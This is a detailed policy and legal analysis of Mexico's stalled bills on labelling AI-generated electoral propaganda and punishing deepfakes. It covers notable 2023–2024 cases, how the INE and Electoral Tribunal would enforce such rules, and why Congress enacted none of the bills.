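# Mexico's bills on AI-generated content and deepfakes in electoral propaganda

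## What did Mexican law already say, and what happened with deepfakes in the 2024 election?

Between 2023 and 2025, members of Mexico's Congress presented several bills to amend the national electoral law. They would have required labels on AI-generated electoral content and allowed the authorities to punish deceptive deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Congress enacted none of the bills. President Claudia Sheinbaum's 2026 proposal to add a labelling requirement to the Constitution also failed.

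The relevant law is the Ley General de Instituciones y Procedimientos Electorales (LGIPE), which has governed electoral bodies, campaigns, propaganda and sanctions since 2014. The Instituto Nacional Electoral (INE), an autonomous body, runs federal elections and investigates complaints about propaganda. The Electoral Tribunal (TEPJF) reviews the INE's acts and decides electoral disputes. Both chambers of Congress, the 500-seat Chamber of Deputies and the 128-seat Senate, must approve changes to the LGIPE. A formally presented bill is called an initiative and normally needs a committee report, the *dictamen*, before a floor vote. The 65th Congress (LXV Legislature) sat from 2021 to 2024, and the 66th (LXVI) sits from 2024 to 2027.

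### What already applied to a deepfake

Article 242 of the LGIPE, in TEPJF's English translation, *General Law on Electoral Institutions and Procedures of Mexico*, defines electoral propaganda as the "documents, publications, images, recordings, projections and expressions" that parties, registered candidates and their sympathisers spread during the campaign to present candidacies to voters. (Article 227 has a parallel definition for the precampaign, when parties choose their candidates.) A synthetic video is an image or a recording regardless of the tool used to make it. So a deepfake that a party or its supporters spread to win votes already counted as electoral propaganda, and every limit on propaganda applied to it. The definition less clearly covers a deepfake spread by an anonymous forger with no visible tie to a party.

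The closest thing to a ban on malicious deepfakes was the rule against electoral calumny. Article 471 defines calumny as imputing false facts or crimes with an effect on an electoral process, and Article 247 requires parties, coalitions and candidates to keep it out of their propaganda. The definition doesn't depend on technique, so a cloned voice in which a candidate admits to taking a bribe imputes a false fact just as a printed leaflet would. But the rule is aimed at accusations, and a fabricated endorsement or a synthetic crowd at a rally probably escapes it. Only the injured person can start the procedure, so a fake goes unexamined if its target ignores it.

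Women targeted by deepfakes had a second legal route. Since a 2020 reform, the LGIPE has treated gender-based political violence against women as a separate offence. *Generative AI and Its Influence on Mexico's 2024 Elections* (May Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo, 2024), a policy paper from the Mexican think tank Eon Institute, quotes the INE's definition. It covers acts or omissions by individuals or public officials, directed at women because of their gender, that undermine or nullify their political and electoral rights, and it expressly includes psychological, symbolic and sexual violence. Because the definition includes individuals, it applies to people whom the calumny rule, addressed to parties and candidates, does not clearly cover. A sexual deepfake of a woman candidate fits the definition fairly easily.

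That kind of deepfake is part of a pattern in the region. International IDEA's *AI and Information Integrity* (2025) says that non-consensual sexual images disproportionately target women in politics, and cites Brazil's 2024 municipal elections as an example. In Mexico, the INE received 205 complaints of gender-based political violence during the 2023–2024 electoral period, 42% of which involved attacks on social media. The available figures classify complaints by channel, not technique, so they don't show how many involved deepfakes.

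Article 456 sets the penalties. A party can receive a public reprimand, be fined up to 10,000 daily units (about 1.1 million pesos at the 2024 rate), lose up to half its public funding and, in serious and repeated cases, lose its registration. A candidate can be fined up to 5,000 units or lose the candidacy. An ordinary citizen can be fined up to 500 units (about 54,000 pesos). The INE can also order the removal of propaganda while a case is open, which is probably more useful than any fine against a fake that spreads in hours.

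None of these provisions mentioned artificial intelligence, and no rule required labels on AI-generated content. A party could therefore publish a synthetic image without disclosing that it was synthetic, provided the image broke no other rule. The LGIPE places detailed duties on radio and television broadcasters, but it had no comparable duties for digital platforms, such as looking for fakes or removing them within a fixed time. By contrast, International IDEA records that Brazil had a ban on unlabelled AI-generated campaign content in place for its October 2024 municipal elections.

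People who worked on elections noticed the gap. In January 2024 Mexico City's electoral institute was still looking for tools and experts to counter AI fakes, according to *IECM buscará frenar las "fake news" con IA en elecciones de CDMX* (Erosa, 2024). The institute held a forum in April, covered in CCO Noticias' *Inteligencia Artificial en elecciones* (2024), where the journalist Deyanira Morán said that Mexico had no clear legislation on AI and that this invited malicious use. The speakers disagreed on a remedy. Rocío Aldeco Pérez, of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), suggested labelling AI content when it is created and pointed to European rules as a model. The consultant Luis Ángel Hurtado thought that regulating the internet and AI would encroach on freedom of expression, and preferred educating the public. Alejandro Cárdenas López, of the Universidad Iberoamericana,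 said that anyone drafting a law faced the difficulty that electoral bodies first have to be able to tell when someone has used AI.

### The cases of 2023 and 2024

Cloned voices appeared in Mexican politics before the electoral process opened. In June 2023 a video circulated in which Santiago Creel, of the opposition National Action Party (PAN), appeared to invite President Andrés Manuel López Obrador to a casino. Infobae's *La verdad detrás de la supuesta invitación de Santiago Creel* (2023) found that the setting came from a real video and that an AI tool had generated a voice similar to Creel's. The video was a deepfake in the ordinary sense and had a political target, but it came too early to be campaign propaganda.

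The most discussed case, an audio recording that spread in November 2023, may not have been a deepfake. In it, a voice like that of Martí Batres, then head of government of Mexico City, talked about who would succeed him. His party, Morena, which also held the presidency, was choosing its candidate by opinion poll. According to La Razón (2023), the speaker allegedly gives instructions meant to keep Omar García Harfuch, the city's former security chief, from winning that poll. Cantú, in *Batman no despega*, quotes the recording's opening line, in which the speaker has just learned that Clara Brugada, García Harfuch's rival, is "way down". Batres said that AI had produced the voice.

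Nobody has settled whether the recording is genuine. BBC World Service's *The Mexican mayor and a deepfake scandal* (2024) tested the clip with current detection tools and ran into their limits, while some people following the affair remained convinced that it was real. May Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo report that experts doubted Batres's denial and saw in it a possible "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains by dismissing a real recording as fake now that convincing fakes exist. Cantú's column, by contrast, treats the audio as artificial and relays an estimate by the researcher Alberto Escorcia that someone spent at least 32 million pesos on spreading it. Even if the estimate is right, it bears on who wanted the clip heard rather than on whether Batres spoke the words. Brugada still became the candidate, and Mexico News Daily's *Morena party candidate Clara Brugada elected mayor of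 Mexico City* put her more than ten points ahead of her nearest opponent in the preliminary count of June 2024.

The Batres affair is an odd basis for a labelling law, although a Morena legislator was citing it as an argument for new legislation by mid-November 2023. A forger would hardly have labelled the clip, and if the recording was real, the deception lay in the denial, which a label on synthetic content would not address. The recording also surfaced before the precampaign opened on 20 November and concerned a contest inside one party. Resolving the dispute required someone who could say with authority whether the voice was synthetic.

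Sheinbaum, then Morena's presidential candidate, was the target of a much clearer fake. In late January 2024, a video showed her apparently offering Mexicans a "marvelous opportunity" to invest 4,000 pesos (about US$233) and earn 100,000 pesos or more a month, with a link to click. Mexico News Daily's *Video circulating of Claudia Sheinbaum is apparently a 'deepfake'* reports that she denounced it on Instagram as a complete fraud, said she had reported it to the social media companies, and mentioned filing a criminal complaint if necessary. The case ended without an official complaint.

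The video used Sheinbaum's likeness to solicit money and did not ask for votes, which puts it outside the LGIPE's definition of propaganda. Mexico News Daily suggested that its makers might also have wanted to damage her candidacy. A lawyer could perhaps have argued calumny, since the video falsely attributed a swindle to her, but only if Sheinbaum had complained to the INE. The video also appeared outside the campaign. May Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo place it shortly after the official start of the campaign, but by their own calendar the campaign ran from 1 March to 29 May, and late January fell between the precampaign and the campaign. Similar scams using trusted public figures continued after the election, which supports reading the video as ordinary crime. Riviera Maya News' *Cybercriminals target Mexico with deepfake attacks using public figures* describes Sheinbaum, by then president,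 warning the public about cloned videos of herself that promoted supposed government investments, such as in the state oil company Pemex. Swindlers had also used the likeness of the president of the Supreme Court.

Campaigns also used AI openly. In December 2023 Xóchitl Gálvez, the candidate of the main opposition coalition, presented "iXóchitl", an AI-driven digital version of herself that delivered her video messages. Gálvez supervised and approved what it said. After the second presidential debate, in April 2024, a poster of Sheinbaum made with generative AI also drew attention. May Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo list both among the five most covered cases of "malicious electoral use", but that label does not fit iXóchitl, because its name made clear that viewers were not watching Gálvez herself.

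This distinction matters for the bills because a labelling duty works best on material like iXóchitl, which a known campaign publishes under its own name, so an authority knows whom to fine. It does little against an anonymous voice clone or a swindler.

### How common was it, and did it move votes?

The only systematic count comes from a media-monitoring review by the German Council on Foreign Relations, which May Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo use. The Council used a monitoring tool to collect 5,934 news items from January to July 2024. The reviewers removed repeats and stories unrelated to the Mexican election, which left 44 cases. They sorted these by target and strategy, and a single case could count more than once. Candidates and parties were the most frequent target, with 27 entries, followed by attempts to shape what people read and see, with 16. Six entries concerned trust in democracy,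 three concerned citizens' ability to vote, and none concerned election infrastructure. The most common strategy was distortion, which means twisting a story or its framing.

Many of the supposed deepfakes were "cheapfakes", made with simple editing tools and no generative AI. May Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo conclude that malicious use was "surprisingly minimal".

The count has weaknesses. The 5,934 figure measures press coverage, much of it duplicated or irrelevant, so dividing 44 by it doesn't give the rate of AI content in the campaign. Because the tool reads news articles, it also misses content that circulated privately without reaching a reporter, and 28% of Mexicans get news through WhatsApp. The paper presents its five leading cases as drawn from the 44, but two of them, the Batres audio and iXóchitl, date from November and December 2023, before the review period began. The figure of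 44 is therefore a minimum, and a slightly imprecise one. It is still better evidence than the alarm of late 2023. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audios Fuel Election Uncertainty in Mexico* (2023), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that fake audio of candidates circulated widely and harmed the public, but it is based on six press articles, five of which carry versions of the same headline.

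No one has shown that the deepfakes affected votes. May Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo drew on 13 experts as well as the media review, and found no clear evidence that even the five most prominent cases meaningfully affected the outcome. They did not survey voters or run an experiment, so they could have missed a small effect. There are general reasons to expect any effect to be small. International IDEA points out that voters already see a lot of deceptive material, and that disinformation works mainly on people inclined to believe it.

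Deepfakes are unlikely to have decided the presidential race, because the margin was so large. According to Mexico News Daily's *Final results show record-breaking 35.9M votes for Claudia Sheinbaum*, she took 59.75% of the ballots, more than twice Gálvez's total. But Mexicans also filled 20,079 local posts that day. A few hundred votes can decide a municipal race, and a national news monitor is most likely to miss fakes aimed at races that small.

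## Who proposed the bills, and what would they have required?

Figueroa (2026), in *Deepkakes y boots apuntan a campañas*, counted at least five stalled proposals in Congress on the use of AI in election campaigns. The count alone does not show how many would have amended the LGIPE.

The proposals described below would have changed laws other than the LGIPE, mainly the Federal Criminal Code and the law on political parties. They show which remedies legislators were considering, but not who sponsored the LGIPE bills or what those bills would have required.

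The titles of bills don't reliably show which ones concern AI. On 10 September 2025, the agenda of the Chamber of Deputies included two bills to reform "various provisions" of the LGIPE, one from Luis Agustín Rodríguez Torres and one from Alan Sahir Márquez Becerra, both of the PAN. Both bills concern quotas for young candidates, according to their texts in Cámara de Diputados' *Diario de los Debates* (2025). The same agenda included a bill on AI from Anayeli Muñoz Moreno of the Movimiento Ciudadano party, but it would have amended the national law on science and technology.

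State bills can cause similar confusion. Diana Bernabé Vega presented an AI bill to Guerrero's state congress on 5 March 2024 (*Intervención de la diputada Diana Bernabé Vega*, 2024). She wanted to amend Guerrero's own electoral law, which has almost the same name as the LGIPE.

### Criminal penalties for fake recordings

In January 2024, Morena's deputies proposed a bill that would have punished some deepfakes with up to eight years in prison, according to Milenio's *Hasta 8 años de cárcel por deepfakes creados con Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The bill covered anyone who used AI to alter videos, audio, faces or voice recordings and meant to pass the result off as real, to the detriment of a person or organisation. Harming someone's public image or reputation would have carried the same penalty. By comparison, an ordinary citizen generally risks no more than a fine under the LGIPE.

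In early March 2024, as the presidential campaign began, the Morena deputy Armando Corona Arvizu proposed an offence limited to audio. His bill would have amended Articles 211 Ter and 211 Ter 1 of the Federal Criminal Code to prohibit people from creating, manipulating or spreading fake audio of public figures in order to deceive, defame or harm. The official summary, in the Cámara de Diputados' *Presentan diputadas y diputados 17 iniciativas en diversos temas* (2024), specifies no penalty and does not define "public figure". The chamber sent the bill to its Justice Committee.

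Corona Arvizu's proposal covered fakes made with AI "or other technologies", so a prosecutor would not have had to prove that someone used AI. A crude edit could have counted, as could a cloned voice. The prosecutor would still have had to prove that the recording was fake, and nobody has settled whether the Batres audio is.

In a bill listed in the same bulletin, Karla Ayala Villalobos of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) proposed changing the national law on violence against women. Using AI to create intimate sexual images, audio or video of a person would have counted as digital violence, whether the material was real or simulated. The bill would have explicitly covered sexual deepfakes of women candidates, though it was not specifically about elections. The chamber sent it to the Gender Equality Committee.

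### A labelling duty for parties

In July 2025 the PAN group in the Tamaulipas state legislature proposed a labelling requirement. Mexican state legislatures can submit bills to the federal Congress, and the group wanted Tamaulipas to submit one to amend four national laws, which cover political parties, government advertising, consumer protection, and telecommunications and broadcasting.

The proposed text from Congreso de Tamaulipas (2025) would have amended Article 25 of the General Law of Political Parties to bar parties from using audiovisual material "edited or generated" by AI in their political and electoral propaganda without telling the audience.

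This duty would have applied regardless of intent or harm. A party that used an unlabelled synthetic crowd to make a rally look bigger would have broken it, even though the calumny rule probably would not have applied. The LGIPE already treats a party's breach of its duties under the parties law as an electoral offence, so the penalties in Article 456 would have been available.

A labelling requirement in Article 25 would have had limited reach, because that article lists the obligations of parties. Independent candidates, sympathisers acting alone and anonymous forgers would not have had to label their content.

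### Four invented cases

The differences are easier to see in examples. Suppose that:

- a party publishes an unlabelled video in which a rival candidate, with a cloned face and voice, confesses to taking a bribe;
- a party uses AI to retouch its own candidate's photograph on a poster;
- a comedian publishes a video parody of a candidate with a cloned voice, clearly labelled as AI;
- an unknown person sends a damaging audio clip of a candidate's cloned voice by private message.

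The table shows how the three most directly relevant proposals would apply to these cases. The results for the two criminal-law bills are based on summaries, so the bills' full wording could change some results.

| Case | Morena's January 2024 bill | Corona Arvizu's bill | Tamaulipas duty for parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated confession | Punishable | Prohibited, because of the audio | Prohibited without a label |
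| Retouched poster | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Labelled parody | Uncertain | Uncertain | Allowed |
| Anonymous voice clip | Punishable | Prohibited | Not covered |

All three proposals would have covered the fabricated confession, but labeling it as AI-generated would have mattered most under the Tamaulipas proposal. A party that disclosed its use of AI would have met that proposal's new duty even if the confession was false, though the existing calumny rule would still have applied. Under Corona Arvizu's bill, a label would have weakened the case that the party meant to deceive, but a prosecutor could still have argued that it meant to defame.

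The result for the poster depends on the word "audiovisual", which does not normally describe a still image. If the party had made the same small change in a video advertisement, the Tamaulipas wording would have required a label, because the video would have been "edited" with AI. Voters could have seen the same notice on a video with smoothed skin as on one with an invented speech.

The parody is the hardest case for the criminal-law bills. Its label makes an intent to deceive difficult to prove, but under Corona Arvizu's bill an intent to defame or harm would also have been enough. Political satire often aims to damage its target, so a candidate could have argued that the comedian meant to harm. Morena's January bill raises a similar problem because, according to Milenio, it treats harm to someone's public image or reputation as a separate ground for punishment. The Tamaulipas duty would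 not have applied to the comedian, and a party publishing the same video would have complied by labelling it.

The criminal-law bills had the wider reach in the case of the anonymous clip because they applied to anyone. A prosecutor would still have had to find the sender, but would not have needed to connect the sender to a party. The Tamaulipas duty would have failed because no party is known to be responsible and because a recording without images may not count as audiovisual.

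## How would the INE have enforced the rules, and what has it done without them?

During an election, complaints about propaganda go through the special sanctioning procedure, a fast-track process set out in Articles 470 to 477 of the LGIPE. The INE investigates and the Electoral Tribunal decides. Complaints that a party had broken a labelling duty would most likely have gone through the same procedure, so its deadlines and rules of evidence matter as much as the wording of any bill.

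In a hypothetical case, a party's official account posts an audio clip on the last day of campaigning, the Wednesday before a Sunday election. In the clip, a rival candidate for the Chamber of Deputies seems to admit taking a bribe. The candidate says the voice is a clone.

### From complaint to judgment

Since this is a calumny case, the candidate has to file the complaint herself with the INE's litigation unit, the Unidad Técnica de lo Contencioso Electoral. She must set out the facts, attach evidence and request any urgent measures she wants, such as removal of the clip. During an electoral process, nights and weekends count towards the time limits.

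| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Admit or reject the complaint | Litigation unit | 24 hours from receipt |
| Propose precautionary measures | Litigation unit | 48 hours |
| Decide on those measures | Complaints Commission (three INE councillors) | Normally 24 hours |
| Hold the hearing | Litigation unit | 48 hours from admission |
| Draft the judgment | One magistrate of the Tribunal | 48 hours from receiving the case |
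| Vote on the judgment | Full chamber | 24 hours from circulation of the draft |

The unit can start with a preliminary inquiry, in which it can ask the party who made the clip, ask the platform about the account, and have an INE official certify the post's contents in case the party deletes it. If the unit needs answers before it can admit the complaint, the first 24 hours in practice start when it receives them. The limits in the table are therefore closer to minimum durations than normal ones.

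The Complaints Commission can order the clip removed as a precautionary measure, without finding anyone guilty. The councillors ask whether the complaint looks well founded at first sight and whether waiting would do harm that a later judgment could not repair. The party can challenge the order before the Tribunal but must obey it in the meantime.

At the hearing the two sides argue orally and can offer only documents and technical evidence such as recordings. The unit then sends the file to the Tribunal. Until 2025 a specialised regional chamber decided these cases, and the loser could appeal to the Sala Superior, the Tribunal's highest chamber. The judicial reform abolished the specialised chamber from September 2025 and passed its work to the Sala Superior, whose first-instance rulings cannot be appealed to a higher electoral court. According to unomasuno's *TEPJF da luz verde a spot del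 PRI; no calumnia a Morena* (2026), the Sala Superior ruled unanimously in September 2026 that the PRI had not committed calumny with a broadcast spot calling Morena's members "the mafia of power".

"Mafia of power" is a general insult, whereas the invented clip attributes a particular crime to a particular person, so it is much closer to calumny. The candidate would still have to show more than falsity, because under its case law the Tribunal also considers whether the accused party knew the accusation was false or was reckless about its truth. A party has a possible defence if it says it received the clip from a stranger and believed it. If the candidate wins, the Tribunal can impose the ordinary LGIPE penalties, from a reprimand upwards.

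If she files on Wednesday evening and everyone uses the full time allowed, the hearing takes place on Saturday evening and the judgment arrives on Tuesday, two days after the vote. The commission can order removal by Friday if the unit proposes it on Thursday, as soon as it admits the complaint. If the unit takes its full 48 hours, the order may come after the polls have closed.

### What the bills would have added

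The two criminal-law bills of early 2024 would have left this procedure unchanged but also let the candidate go to a prosecutor. A criminal investigation would very rarely finish in the last week of a campaign, and the official summaries mention no power to remove a recording quickly.

The labelling duty that the PAN group in Tamaulipas proposed for parties would have changed more. The restriction on who may complain applies to calumny, so anyone, including a voter or a rival party, could probably have reported a missing label. The complainant would have had to prove only that the party had used AI without saying so, not that the confession was false or that the party knew it was.

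That would have made removal easier to justify, since anyone can see whether a post carries a label. But the complainant would still have needed some evidence that the post used AI, and the word "audiovisual" might not have covered a sound-only clip.

### Proving that a voice is fake

The hardest part of the candidate's case is proving to the Tribunal that she didn't say the words. The accused party is presumed innocent, so if it insists that the recording is genuine, someone has to show that it isn't. The procedure limits the parties' own evidence to documents and recordings. A proper voice analysis takes time and a clean sample, which a clip forwarded many times on WhatsApp may not provide. The INE could order a test itself, but only if it can find an expert who works within the deadlines.

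In July 2026, Felipe Fuentes Barrera, a magistrate of the Sala Superior, called legislation on AI in elections one of the most urgent reforms, according to NVI Noticias' *Rumbo a 2027, llama magistrado del TEPJF a legislar sobre IA* (2026). He said judges need experts and tools because it is often impossible to tell whether a voice, an image or a video is real. A new law could supply the experts and a budget for them, but it could not ensure that they can tell what is real. A bill that only added an offence would have given judges more of the cases they already find hard to decide.

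The commission could leave a fake online that voters may believe, or remove a genuine recording because the candidate called it a clone, suppressing true information days before the vote. The councillors would have faced this risk with the Batres audio, whose authenticity nobody has settled. A takedown order based on first appearances is easier to defend when the candidate can offer solid evidence, such as the original recording from which the forger cut the voice.

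### Finding the author

The invented case is also easy because a party posted the clip under its own name. If a new, anonymous account had posted it, the INE would have to ask the platform who controls the account, and the answer might lead to a false name or a server in another country. If the clip spread only through private messages, the INE might have no public post to remove.

The INE described a similar obstacle in its January 2026 proposals for electoral reform. Two of its campaign-finance investigations from 2020 could not be exhaustive because they depended on information from abroad. It asked for a faster domestic procedure for requesting such information, while accepting that nobody can oblige foreign authorities to answer promptly.

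It also asked for power over the platforms. Owners and operators would need an office in Mexico to receive orders from electoral authorities. If a platform had no office or repeatedly disobeyed, the INE could ask the federal digital agency to block it, for a period and in an area that the INE would define. This would help with a platform that ignores letters, but it would not identify an author whom the platform cannot identify. The threat of a block would probably be more useful than a block, because blocking a whole service during a campaign would silence a lot of lawful speech to reach a few clips.

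### What the INE did without new rules

In 2024 the INE countered false content mostly with information. It cooperated with large platforms, including Meta and TikTok, and ran a verification service, Certeza INE, which answered false claims about the voting process. That kind of checking works well when there is an official record to compare a claim against, such as where people vote, but there is no official record of what a candidate said in a private conversation.

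The INE's first AI guidelines were for its own staff and put no duty on parties or candidates. Its executive board approved them on 20 August 2025, together with a work programme for 2025 and 2026. In a June 2026 campaign, covered in Cuarto Poder's *Impulsa INE campaña sobre uso responsable de IA*, the INE presented AI as a support for employees that does not replace their technical decisions, and warned them about false content and automated disinformation.

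The INE could have asked Congress for such a duty in its January 2026 proposals, but it did not. It asked for a legal mandate to use AI in its own work, chiefly in auditing parties' accounts, where the software would process large amounts of data, cross-check sources and help detect forged documents. It also asked for a new LGIPE chapter on auditing digital propaganda. Its five proposals on political communication and propaganda all dealt with radio and television, and none required labels on AI content or punished deepfakes. The INE said it had prioritised proposals its councillors agreed on, so the omission may be due more to disagreement among them than to a lack of interest.

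On 9 July 2026 the INE's General Council, its governing body, approved the method for monitoring news programmes during the campaigns for the 2027 election of the Chamber of Deputies. The proposal covered 73 radio and television programmes, according to El Imparcial's *INE por ahora no tiene contemplado vigilar noticias manipuladas con IA* (2026), and the Council decided not to check them for AI-manipulated news.

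Councillor Carla Humphrey had proposed including AI as a variable. Humphrey (2026) reports in *Inteligencia artificial y vigilancia electoral* that the majority in the vote thought the INE lacked the necessary elements or institutional capacity, and referred the regulation of AI to an internal working group, for an election after 2027. Humphrey replied that the variable would have collected evidence on how campaigns and newsrooms use AI, including whether broadcasters spread false accusations, without regulating or punishing anyone. She said the INE could have used that evidence to write better rules.

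Humphrey has the better argument about the purpose of monitoring, since it is odd to postpone rules for lack of knowledge while declining to gather it. The majority's point about capacity is harder to dismiss, because monitors who can't reliably recognise a synthetic voice would produce unreliable figures. They could still have counted the stories in which a broadcaster mentioned AI. Humphrey also wrote that the internal working groups do nothing, and that the 2025 work programme had not produced even a first version of its diagnosis after more than a year, though fewer than eleven months had passed.

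Eighteen days later, on 27 July 2026, the Council issued recommendations to broadcasters that carry no sanctions. Cuarto Poder's *El INE y el manejo de información en noticiarios* reports that the Council asked news programmes to say when they have used AI to create or alter content that audiences could mistake for real events. It also suggested that they check primary sources and adopt internal policies on AI.

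Al Calor Político's *Alista INE lineamientos para transparentar uso de IA en campañas* (17 July 2026) reports that councillor Norma Irene de la Cruz said the INE was drafting guidelines on AI for the 2026–2027 electoral process. One proposal, which sounded closer to the bills, was that any content made with AI should be expressly identified as such. She wanted clear rules for parties and candidates partly because AI makes campaign material cheaper to produce. There is no sign that the INE had adopted a general labelling rule by early December 2026.

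In September, the INE did adopt narrower rules on children. Vanguardia's *INE endurece reglas para el uso de IA y prohíbe deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Council amended its existing guidelines on minors in political and electoral material to cover AI, and banned deepfakes that simulate minors. The changes apply to campaigns that use images of children and adolescents, as GlobalMedia's *INE regulará uso de IA en imágenes de niños para propaganda electoral* explains, so they don't cover AI clones of adult candidates.

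### Can the INE create a labelling duty by guideline?

The INE could probably require parties to label AI content without the bills, within limits. Its General Council can issue the agreements it needs to carry out its legal functions, and Article 443 of the LGIPE makes it an offence for a party to disobey them. The Council could therefore order labelling, treat an unlabelled video as disobedience and ask for the ordinary penalties.

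A party would challenge the order with two good arguments. Under Mexican law, a regulation may develop a statute but may not add obligations that have no basis in it. The statute must also define punishable conduct precisely enough for people to know what they may not do. The INE accepted a version of the second argument in its January document, where it argued that legal certainty made it essential for the law itself to list the sanctions for judicial elections. At the time, those sanctions were in INE regulations.

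Still, the INE has imposed substantial duties by regulation before. It requires parties to give women candidates at least half of their campaign funding, and in January it asked Congress to put that rule into the statute. The funding rule rests on the constitutional principle of gender parity, and the rules on minors rest on children's constitutional rights. To require labels, the INE would have to rely on something more general, such as voters' right to information or the principle of certainty in elections. That might support requiring labels on realistic synthetic recordings of real people, but it seems a much weaker basis for requiring them on every retouched poster, which De la Cruz's phrase "any content" could include.

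The INE has less power over ordinary citizens and platforms than over parties. Article 443 concerns parties, so fining a citizen for an unlabelled video or requiring platforms to detect or mark fakes would need a clear basis in the law. Citizens and platforms are the most relevant when a clip is anonymous.

A recent judgment shows that the Tribunal is willing to strike down INE rules even when they punish nobody. *TEPJF tumba la 'Variable 14' del INE por vulnerar la libertad* (Zepeda, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Tribunal annulled "Variable 14" of the broadcast monitoring method. The variable would have rated journalists' irony, sarcasm and questioning of candidates. *TEPJF elimina criterio del INE para monitorear descalificaciones* (Aristegui Noticias, 2026) adds that it was meant to capture disparagement that fell short of open aggression, and that the Tribunal saw a risk of inhibiting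 journalists. A narrow labelling rule should be more likely to survive, because whether a party used AI is more a question of fact than whether a presenter was sarcastic, but a broad rule that covered satire would face the same objection.

The Council has also been reluctant to use the powers it has. On 8 October 2026, a majority of seven rejected rules on spending and propaganda in the contests that parties hold before the formal 2027 campaigns. This was the fifth such refusal, according to *INE batea, por quinta vez, reglas para fiscalizar actos anticipados de campaña* (Zepeda, 2026). Timing is now another obstacle to requiring labels, because the electoral process was due to open on 10 September and a party given a new duty halfway through could argue that the INE had changed the rules during the contest.

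## Why was none of the bills enacted?

Most of the bills seem to have stalled in committee, as nearly all bills from individual legislators do in Mexico. Committees rarely explain why they don't act on a bill, so any account of the causes is partly inference. Sheinbaum's 2026 constitutional proposal did reach a floor vote, but deputies defeated it, probably for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Where the bills stopped

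After a legislator presents a bill, the chamber's leadership sends it to one or more committees. A bill that never gets a committee report normally lapses when the legislature ends, although a member of the next one can present the same text again. The LXV Legislature ended in August 2024.

| Proposal | Recorded step | What probably followed |
|---|---|---|
| Morena's deepfake bill, January 2024 | Deputies proposed it | Lapsed in August 2024 |
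| Corona Arvizu's fake audio bill, March 2024 | Sent to the Justice Committee | Lapsed in August 2024 |
| Ayala Villalobos's bill on sexual images, March 2024 | Sent to the Gender Equality Committee | Lapsed in August 2024 |
| Tamaulipas labelling duty, July 2025 | PAN group proposed it in the state legislature | Stalled there or in the federal Congress |
| 2026 constitutional proposal | Deputies rejected it on 11 March 2026 | Ended with the vote |

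Congress had little time to consider the two bills of March 2024 because its ordinary session closed at the end of April. A "stalled" bill can therefore be one still awaiting a report or one that a legislator would have to present again.

Counts of AI bills vary widely. At least five concern campaigns, while Figueroa counts 85 on any subject presented since 2023, of which 67 were frozen in July 2026. Congress mostly approved exhortations, which are non-binding appeals to use AI well, so the other 18 bills did not all become laws.

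Two older counts cover only the LXV Legislature. The Chamber of Deputies' information service counted 36 AI bills in a November 2024 study, and the Instituto Belisario Domínguez, the Senate's research body, counted 87 in a December 2025 report. The electoral lawyer Marco Zavala cites both in his chapter on the 2026 proposal in *Reformar para dominar* (Zavala Arredondo, 2026). Bills filed between the two studies can't explain the difference, because the LXV Legislature had ended before either appeared. The two bodies may have counted different chambers, or one may have included bills that mention AI only in passing. The 87 could also be a mistake, since Zavala cites page 87 for it. Figueroa's 85 covers parts of two Legislatures, so adding it to either number would count some bills twice.

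### The 90-day rule

Under Article 105 of the Constitution, the government must publish an electoral law at least 90 days before the start of the electoral process it applies to. Congress may not make fundamental changes while the process is under way. The Supreme Court treats a change as fundamental if it creates, alters or removes a right or duty of political actors, so a labelling duty for parties would be fundamental.

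The 90 days run back from the opening of the process, about nine months before the vote. It is easy to get this wrong. The consultant Guillermo Ordaz Sánchez, quoted in a press summary from IECM, Mexico City's electoral institute, counted them from the election itself, which would have given Congress until March 2027. The actual cut-off dates were much earlier:

- The process for the 2024 election opened on 7 September 2023, so the last day to publish a new law was 9 June 2023.
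- The process for the 2027 election opened on 10 September 2026, so the last day was 12 June 2026.

The Batres recording surfaced five months after the first of these dates, so a labelling law inspired by it could not have applied to the 2024 election, however quickly Congress acted. The rule probably did not restrict the two criminal-law bills of early 2024, which covered fake recordings in general.

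But the rule only delays a law until the next election, and Congress had two years between the June 2024 vote and the second cut-off. Congress also showed it could amend the LGIPE quickly. The official record of the Cámara de Diputados listed a committee report on vetting candidates on 26 May 2026, and the change was law by 2 June, ten days before the deadline. Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2026) created an INE commission to which parties can voluntarily submit the names of possible candidates for a check on criminal links, but it did not mention AI.

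The 90-day rule explains why no labelling duty applied in 2024, but not why Congress failed to pass one for 2027. The rule does now block late attempts. Electoral Tribunal magistrate Fuentes Barrera called for legislation in July 2026, as NVI Noticias reported, but the cut-off had passed a month earlier.

### Ordinary neglect and the president's agenda

Bills from individual legislators almost never pass. The *Reporte especial de asuntos legislativos* (2026), by the Mexican consultancy Integralia, covers the second year of the LXVI Legislature up to the end of April 2026. In that period, the parliamentary groups presented 4,242 bills, and Congress approved 30 from legislators, or about 0.7%. Belonging to the majority did not help much, as Morena's rate was only 0.85%. State legislatures, the route that the Tamaulipas group wanted to use, sent 40 bills between February and April 2026, and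 none passed.

At a success rate of 0.7%, the chance that at least one of five bills would pass is about 3%. The failure of the campaign bills therefore doesn't need a special explanation, such as hostility to AI rules or lobbying by platforms. The comparison is rough because the figures cover one year of the current Congress, while some of the bills belonged to the previous one, and because bills filed late in that year had had little time to advance.

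By contrast, Congress approved 32 of the 33 bills that Sheinbaum presented in the same period. Integralia adds that many of the legislators' bills that passed had her backing or dealt with the same subject as one of hers. Committees merged bills on the same subject, usually keeping the president's text, and the legislators' versions counted as approved even if none of their wording survived. This is how bills to protect copyright from the use of AI were approved, so Congress was willing to legislate on AI when the subject was on the president's agenda.

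The labelling idea also fits this pattern. The campaign bills stalled, while Sheinbaum's version went from presentation to a floor vote in seven days. Presidential backing got the idea a committee report and a vote, though it could not guarantee success.

A deepfake measure unrelated to elections also advanced in April 2026, when legislators voted on a rule about intimate images. Ayala Villalobos had proposed a similar rule two years earlier. Such a rule depends mainly on whether the person shown consented, and few politicians would gain by opposing it. A rule on political deepfakes requires officials to judge speech about candidates, including speech that one party would like to suppress. That difference may have made it easier to agree on intimate images, although its effect is hard to separate from the low success rate of all bills.

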